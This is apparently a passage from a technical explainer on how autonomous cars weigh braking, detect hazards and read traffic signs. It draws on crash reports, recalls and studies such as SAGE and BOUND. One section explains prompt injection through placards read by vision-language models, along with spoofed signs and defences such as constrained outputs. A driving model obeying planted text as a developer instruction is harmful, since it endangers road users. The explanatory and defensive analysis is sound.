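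Both costs vary. Braking might cost 0.2 with nobody behind, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%, or 20 with a lorry close behind, which raises it to 20%. The cost of a collision depends on everything the object could be. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a dark shape is a person lying in the road, and hitting a person costs 10,000. That possibility alone adds 10 to the cost of driving on, so the car should brake even if the shape is almost certainly a bin bag.

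Steering around the object carries a low penalty if the next lane is empty. But if there is a 5% chance that an unseen vehicle is there, and hitting it would also carry a penalty of 100, swerving has an expected penalty of 5 and braking is better.

Slowing down gives the car time to look again before it commits itself. Suppose this costs 0.2, and the second look catches 95% of dangerous objects but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The car brakes if the second look flags the object and otherwise drives on. The expected cost is

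0.2 + p × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100) + (1 − p) × (0.10 × 2) = 0.4 + 6.7p

| Probability of danger | Drive on | Slow and look again | Brake now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.41 | 2 | Drive on |
| 1% | 1 | 0.47 | 2 | Slow |
| 10% | 10 | 1.07 | 2 | Slow |
| 50% | 50 | 3.75 | 2 | Brake |

With only two options, the car switched from driving on to braking when the chance of a dangerous object reached 2%. With slowing as a third option, it should slow between about 0.4% and 24% and brake at once only above that. In the earlier example, slightly under 0.5% of alarms were real, so even if every unknown object were dangerous, a single alarm would justify slowing down but not braking hard.

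### How detection range limits speed

A second look is useful only if the car can still stop afterwards. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

If a car brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs 90 m to stop from 30 m/s (67 mph). It covers 15 m before the brakes act and 75 m while braking. Halving the speed to 15 m/s cuts the stopping distance by more than two-thirds, to about 26 m (7.5 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while braking).

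Solving the same equation for v gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within its detection range R:

v = −a · t + √(a² · t² + 2aR)

| Detection range | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 20 mph | 15 mph |
| 30 m | 36 mph | 27 mph |
| 50 m | 48 mph | 36 mph |
| 100 m | 71 mph | 52 mph |

The last column applies to a slippery road, or to a car that brakes gently for its passengers' comfort. The 11 m row shows the distance at which the rows of lidar beams became close enough together that at least one would hit a chain 2 cm thick. A car that relied on that lidar alone should not exceed 20 mph where there might be a chain across the road.

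The relevant range is the distance at which the system reliably detects the object, which is much shorter for a brick than for a truck. Waiting half a second for several video frames to confirm a detection raises the distance needed at 30 m/s from 90 m to 105 m.

Slowing early recovers some of this distance. Suppose the car detects an object 150 m ahead while travelling at 30 m/s. If it holds its speed, it has two seconds to decide before it reaches the last point where it can stop, 90 m from the object. If it immediately starts braking gently at 2 m/s², it has about 3.6 seconds and can wait until it is about 55 m away, so it gets more and better views of the object before deciding.

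At high speed, swerving takes less road than stopping. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car travels 57 m during the swerve and the delay before it. At 15 m/s it travels 29 m, slightly more than it needs to stop. Real steering builds up more gradually and needs more room. A fast car may therefore get so close to an object that it can avoid it only by swerving, which is also when a mistake about the next lane does the most harm.

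### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its final report, the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
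| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 m away when its radar first detected her. With the delay and braking assumed above, it needed about 43 m to stop, so it still had just enough room 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 46 m away.

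The software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path because each time it changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions when forecasting where she would go. If the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", it could assign her a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane. If the label was "other", it assigned no goal, assumed she was standing still and ignored her unless she was directly in the car's path. The label "other" therefore made the car less cautious, although an unidentified object in the road calls for more care.

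The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the NTSB found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds the car planned to steer to the right of her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into its lane for that to work. The software detected an emergency and, as designed, did not brake for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. Under the cost rule, Uber had set the penalty for braking during that second so high that no probability of danger could justify it.

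When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds were left when the software detected the emergency. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that with the higher limit, a car that started braking with 1.2 seconds left would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph. Braking too late to prevent a collision can still make it less severe, and the simple cost rule leaves out that benefit.

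The person at the wheel was supposed to be the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and that failures in Uber's safety management contributed.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second pause and allowed braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software identified the pedestrian at about 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased without the pause. It was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster roads, where needless braking is more dangerous.

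### The utility pole and its damage score

In the Tempe crash, the software misjudged where a moving object was going, but autonomous cars have also hit stationary objects. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. The car had no passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

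1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low *damage score*.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. That would make it the penalty for hitting the object in the rule above. A score like this lets a car drive through harmless things such as plastic bags. But if the software gives a pole a penalty of 1 instead of 100, then even when it is certain that something is there, driving on has a penalty of 1 and braking has a penalty of 2, so a car following the rule would hit the pole.

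Better detection can't correct this kind of error. A closer look raises the probability that an object is present, but the mistake is in the estimate of how much damage a collision would do. One precaution would be to assume that hitting any solid object would cause serious damage, and to lower that estimate only on positive evidence that the object is soft, such as fluttering. Waymo did not report the cause of the defect or explain why the pole received a low damage score, so it isn't clear whether this precaution would have helped.

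The first and last conditions show how other parts of the system can hide a wrong score. A mapped kerb, or a parked car beside the pole, would have kept the vehicle away whatever the score. A developer counting collisions in ordinary streets might see no problem until a car entered an alley that had neither. Waymo addressed both weaknesses by updating the software to respond better to poles and adding hard road edges around them to the map.

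### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Waymo's recall covered both generations of its driving system then in use.

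This time the software had detected the hazard and recognised that it might be serious. It chose to slow down, which was right only if the car would learn more as it approached. But standing water looks much the same at any depth, so a closer look adds little. If the car slows and then drives on regardless of what it sees, the expected loss in the earlier example is 0.2 + 100p, where p is the probability that the water is too deep. If p is 10%, the expected loss is 10.2, compared with 2 for stopping.

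A planner that slows down to gather evidence therefore needs a deadline, the last point at which the car can still stop before the hazard. If the probability of danger is still above the braking threshold there, the car should stop. With the figures used above, that point is about 36 m before the water at 40 mph and 11 m at 20 mph. The car had slowed, which moved the deadline closer to the water, so a lack of braking distance would explain the failure only if the car detected the flood very late. Waymo did not report the detection distance.

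Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways" and left the field for the cause blank. The cause may be that the planner penalized stopping more heavily where traffic is fast. That would be reasonable for a plastic bag but not for water that could float a car or sweep it off the road.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, noted that Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy. The restrictions work when the forecast is right, but they can miss floods that aren't caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

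### Braking for nothing

Lowering the braking threshold in response to these crashes until the car stops for everything can cause other problems, as several US investigations show.

After investigating the driverless system of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars' hard braking had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. In one incident that Zoox described, a vehicle came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Zoox had updated the software in all affected vehicles by November 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025.

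Tesla's "phantom braking" affected far more cars but did less harm. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed with nothing ahead of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The investigators found no collisions. Reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, but said that doing so did not rule out a defect.

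Two investigations of Honda concern automatic emergency braking, which acts when the car's software predicts an imminent crash. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from owners of CR-V and Accord models when it upgraded the larger investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall. Honda suggested that some of these owners had misunderstood the system's limits. Many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Newsday reported totals of 47 crash reports and 112 injury reports from all sources. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* opened another engineering analysis for two further models.

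| Vehicles | Number | Reported harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | No collisions | Closed June 2026 without action |
| Zoox vehicles | 258 | 4 collisions, 3 with injuries | Closed March 2025 after a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Nearly 3 million | 47 crash reports, 112 injury reports | Engineering analysis since April 2024, apparently still open |
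| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 3 crash reports, 8 injuries | Engineering analysis since January 2025, apparently still open |

These counts come from complaints and company reports and don't include mileage, so they can't be used to compare rates. NHTSA also noticed that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of recalls and news coverage.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why the Tesla slowdowns caused no collisions. If a following driver copies the braking of the car ahead after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by

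(speed lost by the car ahead) × (following driver's delay)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the following driver reacts in 1.5 seconds. If the front car slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the following driver then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 10 m. If the front car stops completely, matching its braking would take a gap of 45 m, so the following driver must brake harder or hit it. This is why the earlier example gave slowing a much lower penalty than braking. Tesla drivers also typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a driverless car.

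Hard braking can hurt people inside the car even without a collision. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury records. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox's test drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for road debris that did not exist. Both companies pointed to the millions of miles they had driven in testing, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

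A fixed penalty of 2 for every braking manoeuvre is therefore too crude. Losing 10 mph gently on an empty road does almost no harm, while an emergency stop in front of a motorcyclist could do as much harm as hitting the object. The planner should calculate the penalty each time from the traffic behind, the speed and how hard the vehicle would brake.

### When a robot can wait or touch

A slow indoor robot faces the same choices with much less risk. At 1 m/s, with a half-second delay before braking gently at 1 m/s², it stops within 1 m. There is usually nothing fast behind it, so it can stop for any object it can't identify and wait to see whether the object moves away.

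The robot can also learn about hardness by touching the object. If a carton blocks a corridor, the robot can creep forward until it makes contact and push lightly. If the carton slides, the robot can move it aside, and otherwise it can go around. Roboticists call the wider problem of finding a route when a robot may move things out of its way "navigation among movable obstacles". A 50 kg robot moving at 0.1 m/s has a quarter of a joule of kinetic energy, a hundredth of what it would have at 1 m/s. Touching is still a poor choice if the object might be a sleeping dog or a glass vase, so the robot needs a rough idea of what the object could be before it pushes.

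The hotel robot that Liu and colleagues imagine also has time to wait or ask, but it is a thought experiment, so it provides no data on how often waiting or asking would lead to the right choice. A car on a fast road can't touch an object to test it, and it can wait only if it has already found a safe place to stop.

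## Working out whether an object carries an instruction

A vehicle can decide how to respond to a mattress or a pole by comparing the consequences of hitting it with those of braking. This comparison isn't enough for a row of cones, which a car could knock over with little damage but should still obey. The vehicle therefore has to work out whether an object carries an instruction before choosing how to move.

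The official definition of a traffic control device, introduced earlier, is broad. FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023), the general part of the US manual on these devices, covers devices that communicate through colours, shapes, symbols, words, sounds or touch, and includes driving automation systems among the users they can address. Kerbs, speed humps and rumble strips are not traffic control devices, although they change how people drive. Neither are roadside markers with no traffic purpose, such as those that help fire crews find hydrants. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, uses the same definition and adds the signs and signals mounted on school buses.

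This definition depends on purpose, which no sensor can measure, so the vehicle has to infer it from appearance, position and the behaviour of people nearby.

### Evidence that something is a signal

Design is the most obvious clue, since official devices come in standard colours and shapes. But a cone that fell off a truck has the same design as one a road crew put down, so placement helps to tell them apart. A working sign usually stands beside or above the road and faces the traffic it applies to, while a sign lying face up in a lane is probably debris.

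Several cones arranged together are strong evidence of an instruction. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how cars can find their way through roadworks, uses a simple test for a taper, the slanting line of devices that closes a lane. The test requires at least four cones, drums or similar devices on one side of the road, lined up at an angle to the direction of travel. The study uses it only to sort results, but a vehicle could use something similar to tell a closure from a fallen cone. The vehicle would need another test for a row that runs straight across the road.

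People can also direct traffic, but their clothing only partly shows who is doing so. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires nearly everyone working in a temporary traffic control zone to wear high-visibility clothing, so an orange vest suggests that a person belongs to the site, but not that they are directing traffic. A flagger, the worker who does direct traffic, should stand on the shoulder or in the closed lane, away from other workers and vehicles.

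The flagger's main tool is a paddle with STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. To stop traffic, the flagger holds the STOP side towards it with one arm and raises the palm of the free hand above shoulder height. Flaggers show the SLOW side both to slow down moving traffic and to release stopped traffic, but when releasing traffic they also wave the drivers on with the free hand. A stopped car therefore has to detect the hand signal as well as the paddle to determine whether to move off.

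The meaning of a gesture also depends on who makes it. Where opposing traffic takes turns using one lane, FHWA prohibits control by hand movements alone, except by uniformed police and by emergency responders at an incident. A bare-handed wave from someone in an orange vest is therefore weaker evidence of an instruction than the same wave from a police officer.

The behavior of other drivers is another clue. If several cars merge left before a line of cones, the right lane is probably closed. A car that drives past a closure sign is less informative, because its driver may work on the site or be breaking the rule.

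A vehicle can combine these clues by multiplying odds. Suppose a cone has a 20% chance of being part of a closure, which is odds of 0.25. If a placed cone is four times as likely as a fallen one to be standing upright, and ten times as likely to have neighbours in a line, then seeing both gives

0.25 × 4 × 10 = 10

or a probability of 91%. The figures are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the clues are independent. Cones in a line nearly always stand upright as well, so the true probability would be somewhat lower.

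### Shape and colour codes

Sign systems use codes that convey part of a sign's meaning before anyone reads it. These are some of the main US codes, from the manual's general part and its chapter on signs.

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Octagon | Stop |
| Triangle pointing down | Yield |
| Circle | Railway crossing ahead |
| Diamond | Warning |
| Rectangle | Rule, guidance or warning |
| Orange | Temporary traffic control |
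| Fluorescent pink | Incident management |
| Yellow | Warning |
| Red | Stop or prohibition |
| White | Rule |
| Green | Directions and permitted movements |

Shape and colour codes matter because road agencies can legally create new signs. FHWA lets agencies use new wording without a trial if the standard signs don't cover the situation, but the new sign must keep the shape and colour of standard signs with the same function. FHWA warns that drivers may still find some of these messages unclear. New symbols need official approval first, so a vehicle is more likely to meet unfamiliar words than unfamiliar symbols.

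Suppose a car sees an orange diamond on a stand beside the road, with black wording that matches nothing in its training data. It can reason as follows:

1. Orange means temporary traffic control, so the sign probably concerns roadworks.
2. A diamond means a warning, so the sign probably describes a hazard and doesn't prohibit anything by itself.
3. The sign stands upright and faces the car, so it is probably in use.

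The car can now treat the sign as "temporary warning, content unknown". It should slow down, look for cones and workers, and plan for the possibility that its lane ends. It still has no information about what the hazard is, how far ahead it begins or which lane it affects. It also can't determine whether the crew has finished and left the sign behind, although FHWA requires agencies to remove signs that no longer apply.

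A system could infer less from an orange rectangle, because rectangles can carry rules, guidance or warnings. A system that looks only for orange can also miss signs at roadworks. In the US, a ROAD CLOSED sign is black on white even there, because it states a rule. The SLOW side of a flagger's paddle is an exception to the shape code, because the paddle is an octagon, the shape used for STOP.

These codes change little over time, but they differ between countries. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no change to the colour code or the table of shapes. Many European countries put warnings on red-edged triangles, so a car that enters another country needs a different set of rules.

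### Assigning a broad category

The same idea works for objects without an official code. In *partial identification*, a system that can't name an object assigns it to a broad parent category, such as "unknown animal", instead of just "unknown". Zhang, Lu and Betz built a detector called BOUND that does this (*Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, 2025). They argue that a car should wait for an unknown animal, which may move, but drive around unknown debris.

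BOUND arranges its classes in a tree, with specific classes such as "dog" below broader ones such as "animal". It adjusts the score of each specific class by the score of its parent:

adjusted score = y_c × (y_p)^α

Here y_c is the score of the specific class, y_p is the score of its parent and α sets how closely the two are tied. The detector learns a separate α for each class, because a sparrow looks more like a typical bird than a penguin does. With a score of 0.9 for "animal", 0.2 for "dog" and α = 1, the adjusted score for "dog" is 0.18. If the other specific classes also score low, the detector can label the object just "animal".

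Training has to allow such answers. When a box matches no labelled object, BOUND learns that the box holds none of the specific known classes, but it is not penalised for a high "animal" score.

In the first three stages of M-OWODB, the test of everyday photographs, BOUND found between 20.6% and 22.0% of the unknown objects. Of those it found, it assigned 29.9% to the right parent in the first stage, 15.3% in the second and 28.6% in the third. In the first stage, it therefore found and correctly placed only about 6% of all unknown objects.

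A second version of the test puts similar classes into the same stage so that, for example, all the animals are known from the start. Accuracy on parent categories fell to 4–5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can't learn the category "food" if it has never seen any food. A car's detector likewise needs some examples of cones, drums or barricades before it can place an unfamiliar device in the same family.

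BOUND was tested on LVIS, which has about 1,200 classes, with a random third of the classes hidden. It found just over a quarter of the unknown objects and chose the right parent for 79.5% of them when the tree had three levels, but only 38.1% when it had five. Broader categories are easier to get right but give the planner less information.

The choice of categories is a bigger problem for signals. Zhang and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. In one of their examples, a car recognises a construction barrier as an "unknown obstacle" and plans a path around it because the barrier won't move. Driving around the barrier is wrong if it closes the road. A category tree built for driving would need a category such as "unknown traffic control device", and BOUND's tests don't measure how well a detector could learn such a category.

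### Reading a scene with a vision-language model

A VLM can combine many clues without a hand-written rule for each. Roadworks are a demanding test of this ability. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) lists difficulties including shifted lanes, old lane markings, workers, construction vehicles and interference from lights at night.

SAGE splits the job between a VLM and conventional path-planning software:

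1. **Read.** The VLM receives an image from the front camera and the first part of the car's path. It states whether the lane is closed, shifted or open, or the whole road is closed, and which side the hazard is on.
2. **Decide.** It describes the scene briefly, chooses a manoeuvre such as "shift left" and draws a path of 15 points.
3. **Execute.** Separate software generates 120 possible paths and ranks them by geometry. The system ranks the same paths by how close they lie to the VLM's path, then combines the two rankings.
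4. **Check.** The system tests whether the chosen path enters the work area, crosses a line of cones or ends on the hazard side. If so, it looks for a similar path that passes all three tests.

The combined score is

s = 0.7 × (geometric rank) + 0.3 × (VLM rank)

with both ranks scaled from 0 for the best path to 1 for the worst. The lowest score wins.

Liu and colleagues don't let the VLM steer directly because it can interpret a scene correctly and still draw a bad path. They compared its paths with people's written descriptions of the scenes. In scenes where the human driver had avoided the side that the description named as hazardous, 2.25% of the VLM's paths ended on that side. The full system reduced this to 0.69%.

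The SAGE tests used 2,306 real scenes from ROADWork, a collection of roadworks recorded in 16 US cities. A "hard violation" is a path that would hit something, run too far into the work area or enter a line of cones. The violation rates below come from 2,086 scenes in which the human driver's path had no hard violation.

| Method | Average distance from the human path (pixels) | Hard violations |
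|---|---|---|
| LightEMMA, a driving VLM | 14.42 | 5.08% |
| OneVL, a driving VLM | 12.74 | 2.83% |
| SAGE's VLM, steering directly | 12.15 | 3.33% |
| SAGE without its VLM | 12.85 | 2.73% |
| Full SAGE | 11.79 | 1.73% |

LightEMMA had the most violations in the table, even though it had the advantage of a person's written description of the scene in its input. A correct description of the roadworks is evidently not enough if the system can't turn it into a precise path.

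The overall rates also obscure how the system performs in the scenes that matter most, those where the car has to react. In 137 scenes, a car that kept its current speed and direction would have committed a hard violation. SAGE without its VLM committed one in 34.3% of these scenes, and full SAGE in 24.1% (33 scenes). The VLM helps, but a system that fails in about a quarter of these scenes is far from ready to drive alone.

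Delay is another difficulty, because a VLM generates its answer piece by piece and longer answers take longer. On a workstation graphics card, SAGE's VLM took 0.71 seconds to output its reading and decision, in which time a car at 65 mph travels about 21 m. It took 3.08 seconds to finish its path, or about 90 m of travel. The geometric software runs without waiting for the VLM, so the car always has some path to follow.

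OneVL took about 30 seconds to produce a written explanation. Much of that delay came from the released software, which had a standard speed-up switched off, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast such models can run. The accuracy tests gave SAGE each VLM answer without delay. On the road, the car would have driven through part of the scene by the time the answer describing it arrived.

### Misread signs and invented rules

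SAGE's VLM identified the wrong side as hazardous in 5.2% of the scenes where a person's description named one side. When it identified a side, it was right 92.7% of the time. These figures imply that it identified the right side in about 66% of the scenes and gave no single side in about 29%. Giving no side is the safer failure because the system then skips one check, while a wrong side can make it reject a good path.

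Signs with several parts are harder to interpret. *SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) tested vision-language models on 195 complicated Chinese signs cropped from photographs. Human graders marked a description correct only if it covered every element and explained what the sign was for. The best model without special training, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0% of the signs correctly. On construction signs, five models without special training scored between 50% and 71%.

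Some of the errors misstated what a vehicle is allowed to do. One sign banned all trucks from a road during the day and trucks of 1.5 tonnes or more at night. Qwen2.5-VL-7B applied the weight limit to the daytime ban as well, so a light truck following its answer would have entered illegally during the day. On a sign showing six lanes, Pangu-MM-7B mistook a U-turn arrow for a left turn and invented a bus restriction for the right-turn lane. Its description of the sign covered arrows on the left, in the centre and on the right, but its structured summary listed only two directions.

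To reduce such errors, Wang and colleagues trained models to describe each sign first and then break it into functional parts, such as a lane rule or a construction notice. With 726 labelled signs, Pangu-MM-7B improved from 54.1% to 80.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.3% to 73.2%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64.3% to 57.7% on construction signs. The original scores are consistent with a sample of about 14 construction signs, so one or two signs could account for the drop.

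The general-purpose models in this test date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the exact percentages are out of date. The kinds of error are still worth testing for, but many sign tests would miss them. For example, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a benchmark that matches each VLM's answer against a list of class names, which measures whether a model recognises a known sign but not whether it can explain a new one.

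Small text is partly a problem of resolution. ROADWork's images are 1,920 pixels wide, with a focal length of about 2,059 pixels. A letter 15 cm tall at a distance of 60 m is therefore

2,059 × 0.15 / 60 = 5.1 pixels

tall. SAGE shrinks each image to about half as many pixels before the VLM sees it, which leaves the letter less than 4 pixels tall. That is probably too few to tell a 3 from an 8. At 30 m the letter is about 7 pixels tall, but a car at 65 mph reaches the sign a second later. A model that fills in words it can't read may then give a fluent and wrong answer, so "unreadable" has to be an acceptable output.

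### False signals

Some objects look like signals that a vehicle doesn't have to obey. Many aren't meant to deceive, such as a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, or the stop signs on billboards and the truck carrying traffic lights in the earlier driving experiments. FHWA encourages states to keep advertisements from resembling traffic control devices. It also bans advertising on the devices themselves, so a brand name on the same panel as a stop sign is good evidence that the sign isn't official.

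Other false signals are deliberate. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that some driver-assistance systems reacted to projected images of signs and people. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing a real traffic cone on the bonnet. The cars may have stopped because they detected an obstacle touching them, without treating the cone as an instruction.

VLMs add another weakness because they can read text in the camera image. They receive that text and the developer's instructions as parts of one input, so they may follow a sentence on a placard as if it came from the developer. This is called prompt injection. Ordinary sign detectors are less exposed to it because they can only output signs from a fixed list.

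FHWA allows only public authorities, site owners and those they authorise to place traffic control devices, but a vehicle can't tell from a cone's appearance whether one of them put it there.

### Checks and their limits

Physical size is one of the simplest checks. An object's width is its width in pixels multiplied by its distance and divided by the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign that spans 60 pixels at 25 m is 0.75 m wide, which is normal for a US stop sign. If lidar measures the distance as 100 m instead, the sign is 3 m wide and is probably part of a billboard.

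Depth also helps distinguish a real sign from a printed one. A real sign usually has open air around it, so depth changes at its edge, whereas the outline of a printed sign lies in the middle of a larger surface. Flatness doesn't distinguish them, because a real sign is also flat.

Each check can also reject a real signal.

| False signal | What can expose it | Real signal that the same check could reject |
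|---|---|---|
| Stop sign printed on a billboard | No edge in depth around the sign | A stop sign fixed to a wall |
| Stop sign on a T-shirt | It moves with a person | A flagger's paddle |
| Traffic light carried on a truck | It moves and is not on the map | The stop arm on a school bus |
| Sign projected onto the road | Lidar finds only flat road | A painted road marking |

School buses are a serious exception. NHTSA's letter concerns a Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off, while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. A rule to ignore all signs on vehicles would make such failures more likely, so the system needs to recognise both the sign and what is carrying it.

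Maps help mainly with permanent devices, since they often lack recent roadworks. Some road agencies publish the state of their work zones through a data feed called the Work Zone Data Exchange, with entries such as "closed" or "shift left". Liu and colleagues suggest comparing this feed with what the car detects. If the two differ, the crew may have changed the layout since the last update, so the car should check the scene more closely before dismissing either source.

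Machine-readable codes could provide stronger proof. FHWA permits QR codes and similar graphics on signs meant for driving automation systems, as long as human drivers can't readily see them. A road agency could digitally sign such a code to prove who issued it. But anyone could photograph the code and print a copy with the same signature, so the signed message would also have to state where and when the sign applies.

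Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that an instruction is genuine. Lidar can confirm that a panel exists, but not that the words on it are official. Two cameras that capture the same false sign will agree about it, and so will two vision-language models with similar training.

The remaining defence is to limit what any reading can make the vehicle do. SAGE's VLM can't create a new path, only influence the choice among the 120 that the geometric software generated. That influence is still considerable, because with a weight of 0.3, the VLM's top-ranked path can be chosen from as low as 51st place in the geometric ranking if the VLM ranks the top geometric paths last. The final check is more tightly limited and can move the path by no more than 38.4 pixels on average, or about 0.6 m sideways at a distance of 30 m.

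The limits also restrict useful corrections. The final check changed 93 of the 2,306 paths and fixed only about 30% of those that had failed a test. One person compared the original and changed paths without knowing which was which. In the 88 cases with a clear judgment, the number of paths that visibly touched a worker or device fell from 25 to 13.

Fixed answer lists offer some protection against planted text. The part of SAGE's reading that enters the final check has only three possible values: "left", "right", and "none or both". A misleading placard might change that value, but it couldn't add a command such as "ignore the barrier". The placard could still distort the path that the VLM draws, so the list limits only one of the two ways the VLM affects the car.

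A developer could also require more evidence for riskier actions. A single unverified sign might be enough to make the car slow down, while crossing a solid line might take a flagger or a row of cones marking the same route. This would stop a lone false sign from sending the car into oncoming traffic, but it would do much less against false instructions to stop, which would need little evidence. A moving car could recognise a cone on its bonnet because the cone stays at the same distance while the road moves past, but a stopped car has no such movement to compare.

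## Giving signals priority and knowing when they end

A car that has correctly read a closure sign still has to act on it. The planner, which chooses the path and speed, also has to avoid collisions, make progress and keep out of the way of buses and ambulances. When these aims conflict with a signal, the system has to decide which takes priority. It also has to determine how long the signal applies, because an officer's raised palm still applies while a passing van hides the officer.

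### When the closed lane is the cheapest path

Many planners give each possible path a cost and choose the lowest total, as in the earlier comparison of braking and driving on. A signal can enter the sum as one more cost:

total = collision cost + delay cost + λ · V

V is 1 if the path disobeys the signal and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty for disobeying.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph on a freeway. A row of cones closes the lane to its right, and a truck on its left is drifting towards the car. The car can keep its lane and speed, brake and drop behind the truck, or move right between two cones. The penalty for a collision is 100, as before, and λ is 0.5.

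| Path | Collision cost | Delay cost | Signal penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the truck | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Brake and drop back | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Enter the closed lane | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The closed lane has the lowest penalty, and the car can reach it without touching a cone. FHWA's manual advises placing cones along a closed lane at most 2 feet apart for each mph of the speed limit, which is 120 feet (37 m) at 60 mph. A car 5 m long and 2 m wide then has about 32 m, or 1.2 seconds, to cross the line between two cones. It has to move sideways at about 1.7 m/s, a brisk but not difficult lane change.

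The collision cost of 0.1 is the misleading figure because the software calculates it from what it has detected, and the lane looks empty. But a crew closes a lane partly because of hazards drivers can't see in time, such as a worker about to step out from behind a parked truck. The cones provide information that the sensors lack, and the planner has given it a value of only 0.5.

Raising λ to 5 brings the closed lane's total to 5.1, so the car drops back. A large enough hazard elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty, even if the hazard isn't real. If a false alarm added 5 percentage points to the collision risk of both other paths, their totals would rise to 7.0 and 6.2, and the car would drive through the cones.

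Doubt about the signal has the same effect as a low penalty. If the software estimates only a 20% chance that the lane is closed and scales the penalty to match, a λ of 5 falls to 1. The total for the closed lane is then 1.1, slightly less than the total for dropping back.

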